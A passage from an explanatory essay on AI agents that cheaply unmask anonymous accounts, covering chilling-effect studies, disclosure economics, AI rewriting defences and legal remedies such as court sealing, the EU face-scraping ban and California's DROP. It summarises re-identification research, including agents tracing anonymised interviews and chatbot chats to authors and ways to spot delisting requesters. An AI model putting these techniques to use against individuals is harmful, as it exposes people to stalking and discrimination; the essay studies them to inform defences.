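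*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on everyday topics such as dating and health. Over six weeks, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland each received up to 19 prompts containing a notification and a news article. The material was randomly assigned to mention the collection of personal data or not. On abortion, for instance, some people read about new bans in American states, while others read about women there deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used against them. Participants then answered questions about how comfortable they felt with the topic online.

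Mentioning data collection in an article lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion by 0.17 on a five-point scale. A person with a 50% chance of being willing to search for the topic would drop to about 47%, and one with a 50% chance of answering a personal question about it would drop to about 44%. These effects are small, and Festic and colleagues measured them within minutes of the article. Over the six weeks, the same people became more comfortable sharing opinions, by about 0.23 points, but less willing to answer personal questions. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that people hold back more over time.

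People who happened to get more of the data-collection articles were not reliably less comfortable than people who got fewer. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because most participants got a similar number by chance. Readers of an article about women deleting an app may also simply learn a sensible caution about that app.

### Studies that found little

Other researchers have looked for a chilling effect and not found one. Festic and colleagues list an experiment on 500 students in Austria in which learning how companies collect data had no significant effect on behaviour. They also list a study of more than 7 million comments on the Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets. After a law against online hate speech took effect, a slightly larger share of comments disappeared, but people did not write fewer or milder comments.

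In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, guarded their privacy more closely and became more politically active. Some of those with most to fear may not have answered truthfully. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey in which 89.1% of Muslim Americans said they had not changed what they did online, although most believed the government was monitoring them.

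An experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert comes closest to the situation of someone like Denise. They told participants that embarrassing conduct might be published online, a risk unrelated to the government. Penney, who cites the experiment as a challenge to his own findings, reports that this warning did not make people value their privacy more or behave in a less varied way.

Surveys usually find much larger effects than experiments do. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on 87 million Facebook users to target political advertising. Penney reports a survey of over 2,200 American social-media users a few months later, in which 42% said the scandal had changed what they did on Facebook. A quarter said they censored their posts more, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. Yet Facebook reported 185 million daily users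 in the United States and Canada both in the quarter when the scandal broke and in the next one. Some people may have come back after a week, and others may have reported what they wished they had done.

Judges have been sceptical too. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance by lawyers and human-rights groups, and called their costs of avoiding it "self-inflicted". Evidence since then makes it harder to dismiss the effect as imaginary, but better supports a small or short-lived effect than a large and permanent one.

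### Punished for a post

People have more reason to hold back when they have seen someone like themselves punished. Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) found that people held back when others in their social network faced legal threats. Americans have seen several prominent cases since 2025.

In March 2025 immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, and held her for six weeks. The government accused her of supporting Hamas, but the judge who released her said the only evidence it had produced was an opinion article about Gaza that she had co-written for a student newspaper a year before. That summer an official testified that government analysts had worked through a list of about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles critics of Israel. Private people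 had already done the searching for the analysts.

Noncitizen professors testified in the same case that they had stopped going to protests and had cancelled trips abroad. This is some of the clearest recent evidence that people withdraw from groups, although it comes from a few witnesses on one side of a lawsuit. The judge ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment.

In September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and volunteers began collecting the names and employers of people who had posted about his death. By November Reuters had counted more than 600 people who had lost their jobs or been suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined. Some had celebrated the killing, while others had only criticised Kirk's opinions.

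People can also lose jobs over old posts. In December 2025, a woman whom New York's mayor-elect, Zohran Mamdani, had just chosen to run his appointments office resigned after the Anti-Defamation League publicised antisemitic posts she had written more than a decade earlier. Exposure was easier to justify here than in Öztürk's case, because the job was to choose people for public office and New Yorkers had a fair interest in her judgment. But younger people deciding what to post will probably learn from both cases that somebody may be keeping a copy.

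Americans already felt less free to speak their minds before investigating someone cost almost nothing. The political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland compared surveys that asked people whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to. In 1954, at the height of the campaign against suspected communists, 13% said they did not, and by 2019 that had risen to 40%. Gibson and Sutherland link the rise mainly to polarisation among the people around the respondent, not to fear of the government. The question asks people to compare the present with their own past, so it may partly measure nostalgia.

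### When the watcher could be anyone

Nearly all these studies concern governments or large companies. Tucker and Alex Marthews point out in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) that watching everyone gives each person only a weak signal that anybody is interested in them in particular. A driver may panic at a police car by the road but not worry about the NSA. Private searchers are more like the police car because they are interested in a particular person, as Denise's ex-husband would be if he looked her up.

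He also has less power than a government, and power is one of Penney's four factors. But a landlord or an employer can do an ordinary person more harm than the NSA is ever likely to. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in The Week's *Poll*, 86% of Americans were willing to talk about the Snowden story in person, while only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it. Some of that gap must come from people who hardly ever post about the news, but users were also especially reluctant to post if they thought their friends disagreed.

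A private search can also come decades after the post. Suppose that when Denise opened her account in 2012, she thought there was a 0.1% chance each year that somebody would unmask her. That is about a 2% chance over twenty years, so if exposure would cost her $5,000, her expected loss was about $100. Now that unmasking an account can cost a few dollars, suppose the chance is 2% a year. Over twenty years, the chance is about 33% and her expected loss is about $1,700, ignoring that old lapses usually count for less. That risk may be worth taking for a forum that helps her stop drinking, but almost certainly not for an argument about the mayor.

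She would also have to guess what landlords and employers will dislike in 2032. Schauer thought that vague laws chill speech more than clear ones, and those future dislikes are harder to predict than what a vague law prohibits.

People cannot react to searches they never hear about. A landlord who turns Denise away after a $3 search is unlikely to tell her why. Private searches could therefore become routine without making many people hold back, and those people would go on posting and suffer for it later without knowing. A few well-publicised dismissals could silence people who were never in much danger. Google's users behaved roughly this way when they did not react to four years of actual collection but did react to a week of headlines. If so, how much people hold back will depend more on the news than on the real risk, and lawmakers will find it harder to learn what the public thinks,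 as in Ali and Bénabou's model.

None of the experiments described here told participants that an AI agent could identify them or write a profile of them, so they cannot show how people respond to that prospect. A forum could test this directly without much difficulty by telling a random half of its members what it now costs to unmask an account, then counting the posts from each half over the following year.

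### Speech that anonymity silences

Harassment also makes people hold back, and many harassers rely on obscurity themselves. Penney describes how someone impersonated the novelist Stephanie Feldman on Twitter using only a photo and a login. The impostor made her appear to support the killing of white men. She received threats every day for months, began to censor her own writing, and became too frightened to promote a book she had edited. In another case, a musician cancelled concerts and eventually gave up her singing career because a man kept sending her messages. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 2023, and Penney complains that it ignored the messages' effect on her freedom to perform.

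He argues that lawmakers have to weigh one chilling effect against another, and that some are good. A cheap agent that could name Feldman's impostor might have let her go back to writing freely, and might have deterred the impostor from starting. The same agent could just as easily have told the people who sent the threats where she lived.

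## Is it better to disclose, to hide or to stay silent?

Sharing less from now on does not protect people from what is already on record, such as Denise's rent case and her three hundred posts. When she applies for a flat, she can mention them, try to make them harder to find, or say nothing and hope the landlord doesn't find them. Saying nothing used to be the obvious choice for most people with a past lapse. It works less well when others take silence as a bad sign, and hardly at all when the landlord has already looked them up.

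### Why silence can collapse

Unraveling happens when people come to read silence as bad news, so that almost everyone ends up disclosing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the logic separately. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie about them. If he can disclose the facts at no cost, and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, the buyer should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing facts are very bad. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

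Suppose workers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each worker knows their own quality and can prove it. Employers pay those who prove it exactly what they are worth, and pay everyone else the average worth of the workers who stay silent. If nobody discloses, everyone gets 50, so every worker above 50 gains by disclosing. Their disclosure lowers the average of those who remain, which gives more workers a reason to disclose. The table shows this process when proof is free and when it costs 10.

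| Round | Proof is free | Proof costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody discloses; silence pays 50 | Nobody discloses; silence pays 50 |
| 1 | Those above 50 disclose; silence pays 25 | Those above 60 disclose; silence pays 30 |
| 2 | Those above 25 disclose; silence pays 12.5 | Those above 40 disclose; silence pays 20 |
| 3 | Those above 12.5 disclose; silence pays 6.25 | Those above 30 disclose; silence pays 15 |
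| End | Everyone above 0 discloses; silence pays 0 | Those above 20 disclose; silence pays 10 |

When proof costs 10, a worker of quality 20 earns 10 whether they prove their quality or stay silent, so workers below 20 stay silent. In general, if proof costs *c*, only workers of quality below 2*c* stay silent. Cutting the cost from 10 to 1 leaves only the bottom 2% silent.

Most of these workers would have been better off if nobody could prove their quality. Proof costs 10, so only those of quality above 60 end up with more than the 50 they started with. Someone of quality 50 pays for proof and is left with 40, because staying silent would now bring in only 10. Average pay falls from 50 to 42, since four in five workers have spent 10 on proof that made nobody more productive.

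Telling part of the truth doesn't help much either. Milgrom's salesman can make vague claims as long as they are true, but a sceptical buyer will assume the worst that each claim allows. If Denise says that she has paid her rent on time for the past ten years, a landlord who thinks this way will suspect that she paid late the year before that.

### How far it goes in practice

Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann tested the theory on 204 people in a Berlin laboratory, as Benndorf describes in *Privacy and Economics*. The participants played in groups of six. In each of 15 rounds, every player received a number showing what they were worth to an imaginary employer. They could pay 100 to prove it, or stay silent and get the average worth of the silent players. The numbers differed from round to round. Overall, the theory predicted that players would disclose half the time, and they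 did so 41% of the time.

In some sessions, the instructions called the number the player's health and the proof a health certificate. Disclosure then fell to about 36%, even though nobody's actual health was involved. Some people evidently dislike being asked for medical proof enough to give up a little money.

The players who wrongly stayed silent were mostly near the bottom. In one set of numbers, everybody except the worst player should have disclosed. In the neutral sessions, the best player, worth 607, did so 96% of the time, but the second-worst, worth 448, did so only 35% of the time. The second-worst player had to work out that the best player would disclose, that the next-best would therefore disclose too, and so on down the line. Disclosing also brought that player only a small gain, earning 348 instead of the 324 from staying silent along with the worst player.

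Players got better at this with practice. Benndorf and his co-authors suspect that real markets unravel further, because people decide one after another and can see what others have done. A follow-up used real people as employers and made the cost of proof negligible. Disclosure rose sharply, as the theory predicts, though the least productive workers still disclosed too rarely.

Unraveling also requires receivers to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that players in a similar game disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but that many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. A landlord who lets one flat every few years may never learn what an applicant's silence usually means, but a letting agency that sees thousands of applicants probably will. Staying silent is therefore safer with individuals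 who rarely make such decisions.

In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) describes cases where the process stopped early. Before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them and fattier ones didn't. Shoppers could guess that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but they couldn't tell which ones were the fattiest. When colleges made admission test scores optional, the highest scorers sent theirs in, but many Black and female applicants with decent scores did not. The researchers suggested that these applicants shared a view that the test was unfair. Such solidarity can protect people, but Peppet doubts it will form around information that is worth a lot of money to those who disclose it.

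### Voluntary in name only

Peppet worries mainly that people will lose their privacy through choices they each make freely. His examples include car insurers that gave discounts of up to 25% to drivers who accepted a monitor, and a service that let job applicants and tenants hand over verified reports on their own criminal records, evictions and drug tests.

In an invented example, an insurer charges every driver $1,000 a year because half of them cost it $800 and the other half $1,200. The careful half accept driving monitors and pay $800. The insurer can now guess that anyone without a monitor costs about $1,200, so it charges them that much. A careful driver who refuses a monitor because he dislikes being followed then pays about $400 a year more than one who accepts. Nobody has forced him to accept, but the discount now works as a fine for refusing. An executive whose company was installing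 iris scanners across the Mexican city of León likewise said that opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than joining.

Privacy law usually tries to give people more control over their information. Peppet thinks this doesn't help here, because people who control their information can be pressed to disclose it. Forbidding the question often fails too. If employers may not ask women whether they plan to have children, women who don't can still say so, and employers may draw conclusions about the others. Banning disclosure works better. American regulators stop banks from publishing the results of their inspections, because healthy banks would advertise theirs and customers would pull their money out of the rest. But Peppet considers it both bizarre and unconstitutional to stop individuals from putting true facts on their own résumés.

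Unraveling can also do some good. The employer in the earlier example passed over 70 people without convictions because he could not ask about records. If proof of a clean record cost a few dollars, they could attach it to their applications and get their callbacks. The 30 people with convictions would be no better off than when the form asked about them. Whether proof is welcome depends a good deal on which group one is in, and on whether the lapse tells the employer anything relevant to the job.

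### When the landlord can look for himself

In the simplest version of unraveling, the landlord knows only what applicants prove to him. Now he can spend $3 and look for himself, so applicants with clean records don't have to prove it. Silence may even become less suspicious, because if he searches and finds nothing, he has less reason to wonder why an applicant brought no certificate. But if he finds the 2011 complaint, Denise has hidden nothing by staying silent and has lost the chance to explain.

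She still has some choice over when he learns of it, what he learns along with it and who else finds out. Choosing which facts about oneself to reveal, to whom and when is called selective disclosure.

To see when she should speak first, suppose she has a 50% chance of getting the flat if he knows nothing, 30% if she tells him about the case and shows him that she settled, and 5% if he discovers it unaided. If *q* is the chance that he will find it, staying silent gives her a chance of

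50% − 45% × *q*.

At *q* = 2%, roughly what she could have assumed when the file was only paper in a box, silence gives her 49% and telling him would be a mistake. At *q* = 70%, silence gives her about 19% and she should tell him. Silence and telling him are equally good for her when *q* is about 44%. The numbers are invented, but many people are probably crossing such a threshold without noticing, and will stay silent out of habit when telling would serve them better.

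By speaking first, she can also supply the context. A search might turn up the complaint but miss the settlement, because the proof that she paid is on paper. She can also choose what to tell each person. The landlord has some claim to know about the rent but not the drinking, so she can tell him only about the rent, although a search may reveal both to him.

Peppet saw another advantage in people supplying their own verified records, since they can correct errors. By one count he cites, a quarter of credit reports contain serious mistakes. This works for a debt wrongly recorded as unpaid, but not for a stranger whom software has wrongly matched to heronlake, because no record exists that could show she never wrote those posts.

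A person can also avoid having anything to disclose by not finding out, for example by never taking an HIV test. In Schudy and Utikal's (2017) *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from collecting personal data?*, laboratory participants could learn a test result before dealing with another player. They generally chose to learn it when it would stay private, and did much the same when it might leak. (In an earlier version of the experiment, the chance of a leak was 50%.) They were less willing only when the other player was certain to see it. People seem to tolerate a fairly high risk of exposure, but near-certain exposure could keep some of them from a diagnosis they need.

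### Admitting it first

Lawyers have long advised clients to admit a damaging fact before the other side brings it up, a tactic psychologists call "stealing thunder". In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it on students acting as jurors. In one version of a criminal trial, the prosecutor revealed that the defendant had earlier convictions. In another, the defence lawyer mentioned them first and the prosecutor then repeated them. The convictions hurt the defendant less in the second version, apparently because the jurors found the defence more credible. The tactic also worked in a civil case with a witness who had something to hide.

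Ten years later, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that jurors also seemed to see the fact itself as less serious, perhaps because the side it hurt had disclosed it. But the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defence had used a tactic on them. This suggests the tactic will work less well if it becomes common. When an agent can find most lapses, people will admit them because they expect to be found out, and listeners who know this will have less reason to admire their honesty.

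The tactic also suits a courtroom better than a rental application. Those jurors were going to hear about the convictions anyway, whereas Denise might tell a landlord who would never have searched. The landlord is choosing among a hundred applicants rather than judging one defendant, so a candid applicant with an old rent case still has to compete with several who have none. The experiments also didn't cover lapses so serious that no listener would care who mentioned them first.

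Early disclosure is therefore free, but it is a reasonable risk mainly for people whom the other side wants to keep. A hospital that badly needs a surgeon will listen to how she stopped drinking. Denise has the same advantage with the man she has been seeing since spring, who probably cares whether she is honest with him and isn't comparing her with ninety-nine others. Telling him first may help her a good deal. Telling the landlord first may only make his refusal slightly more polite.

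### Other names, deleted posts and private groups

Many people already hide information about themselves instead of disclosing it. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, cite earlier studies in which people kept separate accounts for friends and employers, opened throwaway accounts for a single question, or gave false personal details. The twelve Americans they interviewed, all worried about privacy, cleaned up their personal information by hand, one app at a time.

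Using several names limits how much any one discovery reveals. Suppose Denise had spread her three hundred posts evenly over thirty accounts, and that a searcher had a 2% chance of unmasking each one, independently of the others. The searcher would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98^30) of unmasking at least one account, but each account would reveal only ten posts. Ten posts about running might do her no harm. The protection fails if the searcher can work out which accounts belong together.

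Software can do some of that. Pham and colleagues, who tried to trace anonymous chatbot conversations to their authors, also grouped conversations by author without knowing anyone's identity. On a scale where 1 means perfect grouping, they scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.1 to 0.3 for crude methods such as random sorting. They also had less success in naming people when the known conversations were older. Both results come from chats with AI models, many of them very short, so results for forum posts may differ. The findings suggest that people who change names would be harder to trace if they also waited before posting again and changed the subject, but changing the subject isn't practical for someone who uses a forum to talk about drinking.

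Deleting posts hides them from an agent that reads only the live web, but not from anyone who kept a copy. They may also survive in an archive, or partly in a model trained on them. Deletion is best done quietly, because trying to remove something can draw attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house, one of thousands he had taken of the Californian coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her lawyers. In the following month, more than 400,000 people visited the site that hosted it.

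Denise can at least investigate herself first, for about what the landlord pays. AI may eventually clean up what she finds as well. When Xu and Li showed 116 Americans nine ideas for privacy agents, the three favourites all dealt with information people had already shared. One would occasionally ask its user what they still wanted public and adjust their old posts to match. Participants tended to trust an AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. But they saw the agents only in illustrated stories, and an agent that can delete ten years of someone's posts could also make serious mistakes.

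Making a group private keeps out search engines and the agents that depend on them, but members can still pass on what they read. If a group has forty members and each has a 1% chance per year of passing something on, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 33%. Privacy also hides the group from the people it is for. Denise found the drinking forum because strangers could read it.

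### Rewriting with AI

The clues that identify people are mostly in what they write, so a natural defence is to have an AI rewrite it before anyone else sees it. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, chosen because an earlier search had traced each to a specific person or a few candidates. They rewrote the interviews in several ways, then had three AI models with web access try to identify the speakers again. They also measured how much of the useful detail another model could still recover from each rewritten text.

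| Treatment | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names, dates and other identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One request to an AI, with detailed instructions on what to keep | 23–33 | 97% |
| One request to an AI, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| An older method that rewrites until a model can no longer guess personal facts | 10–12 | 66% |
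| The team's own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement at its strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover the three attacking models. Most organisations that publish transcripts use something like the first treatment, which left between about half and three-quarters of the speakers exposed. The careful instructions did worse than the minimal ones. They told the AI to preserve valuable details, and it seems to have kept identifying ones because the two were often the same.

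The team's method starts with an attack, in which an AI agent searches the web and adds whatever might identify this particular person to a list of eight standard facts, such as age, occupation and place of birth. A model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those facts, and the software marks every passage that changed. Finally, a model writes several replacements for the marked passages only, and the software picks the version that reveals the least. When the team left out the search and used only the eight facts, the attackers identified 3 to 14 speakers instead of 0 to 7. For heronlake, the eight facts would cover the dentist's and the divorce but could miss the yellow jacket.

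These people were unusually exposed, so the method might protect an average person better than the table suggests. But the attacks did not use the best models available by late 2026, and Li and colleagues offer no guarantee against later ones. The searcher has the advantage with any text that others can copy, because the publisher has to choose a defence once and the searcher can try again every year with a better model.

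Lighter rewriting barely worked either in Pham and colleagues' tests of services that pass a user's questions to a chatbot company without identifying the sender. One defence put every message into the same formal style, and another replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, signatures and catchphrases. Neither made much difference to how many users the attack could link to their earlier conversations. People ask about the same things whatever style they use, and a user counted as linked if the attack matched even one conversation, so a user would have to disguise every conversation to be safe.

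Pham and colleagues also added a passage to each conversation to mislead the matching software about its subject. This made it harder to group conversations by author but hardly changed the share of users whom the attack could name, and they admit that an attacker who knew to look for such passages could get around them. A simpler way to mislead a searcher is to change a few details, such as by claiming to work at a vet's. No test cited here measured how well that works, and it can lead the searcher to an uninvolved person who does work at one.

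People with little money can afford to have a model rewrite their text. In Li and colleagues' tests, models that anyone can download and run at home did as well as a commercial one, although the tests used another company's model for the first search. The bigger problem is that rewriting can make the text less useful. Losing a quarter of the detail does a lot of harm to an interview, and perhaps more to a post for people who are trying to stop drinking, who answer because they recognise the story. Rewriting new text also doesn't protect what someone published in 2012.

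### Sharing nothing or sharing everything

Half-measures such as an anonymous account or a harmless public profile protect privacy less as inference improves. *Frontiers: Digital Hermits* (Miklós-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2024) models a company that buys data from its users, who can share nothing, only facts that aren't sensitive, or everything. As the company gathers more data, it gets better at guessing the sensitive facts from the others. More new users then share nothing (the "digital hermits"), more share everything, and the middle group shrinks, even though the company pays more for data.

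A simplified version shows why. Suppose the company pays $4 for harmless facts or $10 for everything, and users would lose between $0 and $50, spread evenly, if a sensitive fact were exposed. If the company has a 10% chance of guessing the sensitive fact from the harmless ones, a user who would lose $30 should share only the harmless ones, because the $4 payment exceeds the expected loss of $3. If the chance rises to 40% and the payments rise to $5 and $11, the same user shares nothing, because sharing the harmless facts would now bring an expected loss of $12 for a $5 payment.

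| Chance of guessing the sensitive fact | Share nothing | Share harmless facts | Share everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| 40% | 75% | 5% | 20% |

The extra people share everything because holding back now protects them less, so they may as well take the larger payment. The amounts are invented and the original model is more detailed, but it also implies that rules about who controls data don't address the harm if the company can infer what a user declined to share.

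In a laboratory experiment, Benndorf and Normann offered participants cash for personal details that a large German telecommunications company would use for marketing. About five in six sold their contact details, some for as little as €5. The other sixth persistently refused, and those who refused in another version of the experiment turned down as much as €50.

A landlord may be suspicious of an applicant with no online traces, even one who never posted anything. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 30 have no traces because they never posted, and 10 because they removed them. An applicant without traces then has a 25% chance of having hidden something. If only 2 had never posted and 10 had still removed their traces, the chance would be 83%. People who never post therefore attract less suspicion when many others don't post either, such as older people and those who find the internet dull.

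Some people would also lose their living if they retreated. A freelance designer, a shopkeeper or a journalist has to be findable, and people who need strangers' help, as Denise did, have to tell them something. Retreat is easiest for people with a secure job, friends nearby and no need to look for work, who already tend to have less to fear from a landlord.

### Denying it

Someone exposed by a search can claim that the evidence is fake. As AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce, that claim becomes more believable, even when it is a lie. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

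Suppose 5 people in a group of 100 have each written something damaging, and a screenshot of each message is circulating. If forgers target one in a thousand of the other 95, about 98% of the damaging screenshots are real, and denying one is hopeless. If forgers target one in twenty, only about 51% are real, and a guilty person's denial is about as plausible as the accusation. People targeted by forgers gain little from this, because their denials sound just like those of guilty people.

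Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a true story misinformation, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. They presented real scandals with invented replies from the politicians involved. Falsely claiming misinformation won a politician more support than apologising or saying nothing. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video, though video was harder to fake then than it is now. This doesn't contradict the mock trials, because the lawyers there confessed before the accusation, whereas the politicians replied after it. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest a rather cynical strategy of confessing early or, failing that, denying the story.

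How well a denial works depends on where the evidence comes from. Denise could plausibly say that somebody faked a screenshot of heronlake's posts. That would be harder if the forum's operator still had the originals, and she could not say it about a complaint that a clerk stamped in 2011. When forgery is easy, records with a trustworthy keeper are more valuable as evidence. The paper file used to protect her because it was tedious to read, but it becomes the hardest evidence for her to deny.

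The dividend also goes mostly to people who have an audience. A senator accused of something can respond publicly, and his supporters want to believe him. The landlord never tells Denise what he found, so she can't deny it. The 101 applicants whom the screening firm linked to a stranger's drinking had no chance to deny it either, though their denials would have been true.

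## What could make investigation harder again?

People can do little on their own to protect information that is already public, so the remedies are up to courts, websites, lawmakers and AI companies. Whoever controls the records, the search engine or the AI model can make searching harder. A rule that limits what a landlord may do with a finding makes it less useful to him. Many such rules were written before AI agents existed, and agents can get around a good number of them.

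### Limits on copying websites

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites cap how fast software can request users' data, detect scraping (automated copying) and restrict bulk downloads. These measures would hinder mass searches far more than a search for one person. Suppose a forum shows 20 posts a page and allows each visitor 1,000 pages a day. An agent can read heronlake's three hundred posts in 15 pages, no more than a curious member might load in an evening. A system that compares 89,000 accounts with a list of names has to copy them all first. At ten pages an account, that would take one visitor almost two and a half years, although a searcher who rents a thousand internet addresses could finish in a day.

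In 2023 Reddit began charging heavy users for its data and cut off Pushshift, a service that had kept a public copy of nearly everything posted there. Academics lost an archive that many studies had relied on, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies and shared them. The restriction mainly hindered researchers who obeyed it, and did little to protect anyone whose posts were already in the archive.

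### Closing court files

American federal courts have deliberately restored some of the practical obscurity of paper files kept in a courthouse. Since 2007, lawyers have had to cut Social Security and bank account numbers down to the last four digits and refer to children by their initials. In immigration and Social Security cases, anyone may read the full file on a computer at the courthouse, but from home the public can get only the list of filings and the judges' decisions. An agent working online therefore can't read the full file, though a reporter with time to visit the courthouse still can.

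The evidence on redaction is mixed. In a 2023 study by Nyffenegger and others, cited by Lermen and colleagues, even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia pages. But newer agents with web access identified half or more of the speakers in Li and colleagues' interviews after software had removed the names.

California closes eviction files to the public unless the landlord wins within 60 days of filing. If Denise's landlord had sued to evict her where such a law applied, her settlement would probably have kept the file closed for good. The law also protects bad landlords, because a reporter looking for landlords who file hundreds of weak cases can't see the cases that failed.

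People with convictions used to have to petition to get their records sealed, and most never did. Pennsylvania passed the first "clean slate" law in 2018, and about a dozen states now use software to find eligible old convictions in court databases and seal them automatically. Michigan's system started in April 2023 and clears up to two felonies after ten years, with exceptions for serious crimes. State officials expected it to reach more than a million people. Automatic sealing may not help people find work as much as expungement helped those who petitioned for it, since Amanda Agan and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing an existing record did not raise employment on average, except in gig work.

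A court can seal only its own copy of a conviction record. A background-check company that bought the court's data in bulk may keep selling the record until it updates its files, and an agent can still find the local newspaper's report of the trial.

### The European ban on scraping faces

With face recognition, a searcher can start from a photograph alone, such as the one of Denise in the yellow jacket. Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs from websites and sells a service that matches a picture of a stranger to other pictures of the same person, with links. According to noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos.

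The European Union's AI Act has banned the building of such databases since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The purpose is to create or expand a database that can be used for recognising faces.
- The system scrapes images without targeting particular people.
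- The images come from the internet or from security cameras.

The rule has no exception for the police. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that a scraper breaks the rule even if it obeys websites' instructions to automated visitors. Posting pictures of yourself on social media does not count as agreeing to be in a face database.

The ban does not cover an agent that collects every photo of Denise, because the agent is targeting one person. It also does not cover scraping voices, or scraping faces without AI. The Future of Privacy Forum sees another possible gap for databases built before the ban, which the police might still be allowed to use.

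Clearview's record suggests that enforcement is the larger problem. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands had fined it a total of roughly €100 million under the EU's general data-protection law. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that, according to noyb, the company has no establishment in the EU and has not paid. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria because prosecutors there can pursue the company's managers personally.

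Britain has got a little further. *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), from the ICO, the British data regulator, describes a £7.5 million fine against Clearview in 2022 and a 2025 ruling in the regulator's favour, which the company then got permission to appeal. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company is still fighting the fine and says an order to delete data could end its business. If so, a deletion order would be a much stronger penalty than a fine, provided a court could enforce it.

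A working ban would also have a serious drawback. In 2019 American investigators used Clearview to identify a man who had sexually abused a child, after it found his face in the background of someone else's photo on Instagram. A more ordinary search would probably have missed him.

### Removing results from searches

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a forced sale of property to recover Mario Costeja González's social-security debts. He resolved the matter, but more than ten years later a Google search for his name still led to the notices. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour, holding that people can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in finding it outweighs their privacy. The newspaper could leave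 its page online.

Google reports that it has agreed to about half of the several million removals people have requested. The results disappear from searches for the person's name, but a determined searcher can notice that they are missing. In 2016 Minhui Xue and colleagues studied 283 British news pages that Google had delisted and worked out who had made the request for 80 of them. One way to identify the requester is to search for each name a page mentions and see which search fails to return it. This is tedious for a person, but an agent can do it in a few minutes.

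Delisting would also hide a page only from searches for the name "Denise Pratt", so an agent could still find it by searching for a dental receptionist, a town and unpaid rent. In 2019 the Court of Justice also ruled that EU law does not oblige Google to delist results worldwide.

Delisting also leaves a public decision to a private company, which decides most cases without hearing from the people who would want to find the page. A Dutch court ordered Google to delist an unofficial blacklist that named a surgeon whom a disciplinary panel had sanctioned over a patient's care. The ruling was defensible because she was still allowed to practise, but some of her future patients would have wanted to know about the sanction.

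### One request to every data broker

Data brokers compile and sell information about people they have no dealings with. The law professors Chinmayi Sharma, Thomas Kadri and Sam Adler interviewed a woman whose former partner was stalking her, at least once while armed. She changed her name, home and career and stopped using the internet, but he could still find her. She would have had to send hundreds of separate requests to have brokers delete her details, and any broker could have bought the details again the following month.

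California's Delete Act replaces those requests with one. The California Privacy Protection Agency, or CalPrivacy, runs an online platform, DROP, which opened to residents in January 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the procedure. A resident enters details such as a name, phone number and email address, and the platform turns each into a scrambled code. Brokers download the codes, scramble their own records in the same way, and learn whose record to delete only when the codes match. They have had to do this since 1 August 2026, and must delete matching information within 45 days. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, a broker that acquires the information again must delete it again.

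DROP had over 550,000 users and more than 650 registered brokers by the beginning of October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of those users, 99% had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports more than 600,000 users by late November, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. That is over 120 million deletions, though the users are only about 1.5% of California's population.

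These are the best figures for any remedy here, but they count deletions that brokers reported themselves. Nobody has yet shown that DROP's users are harder to find. Researchers could test this by running the same agent on volunteers before and after they sign up.

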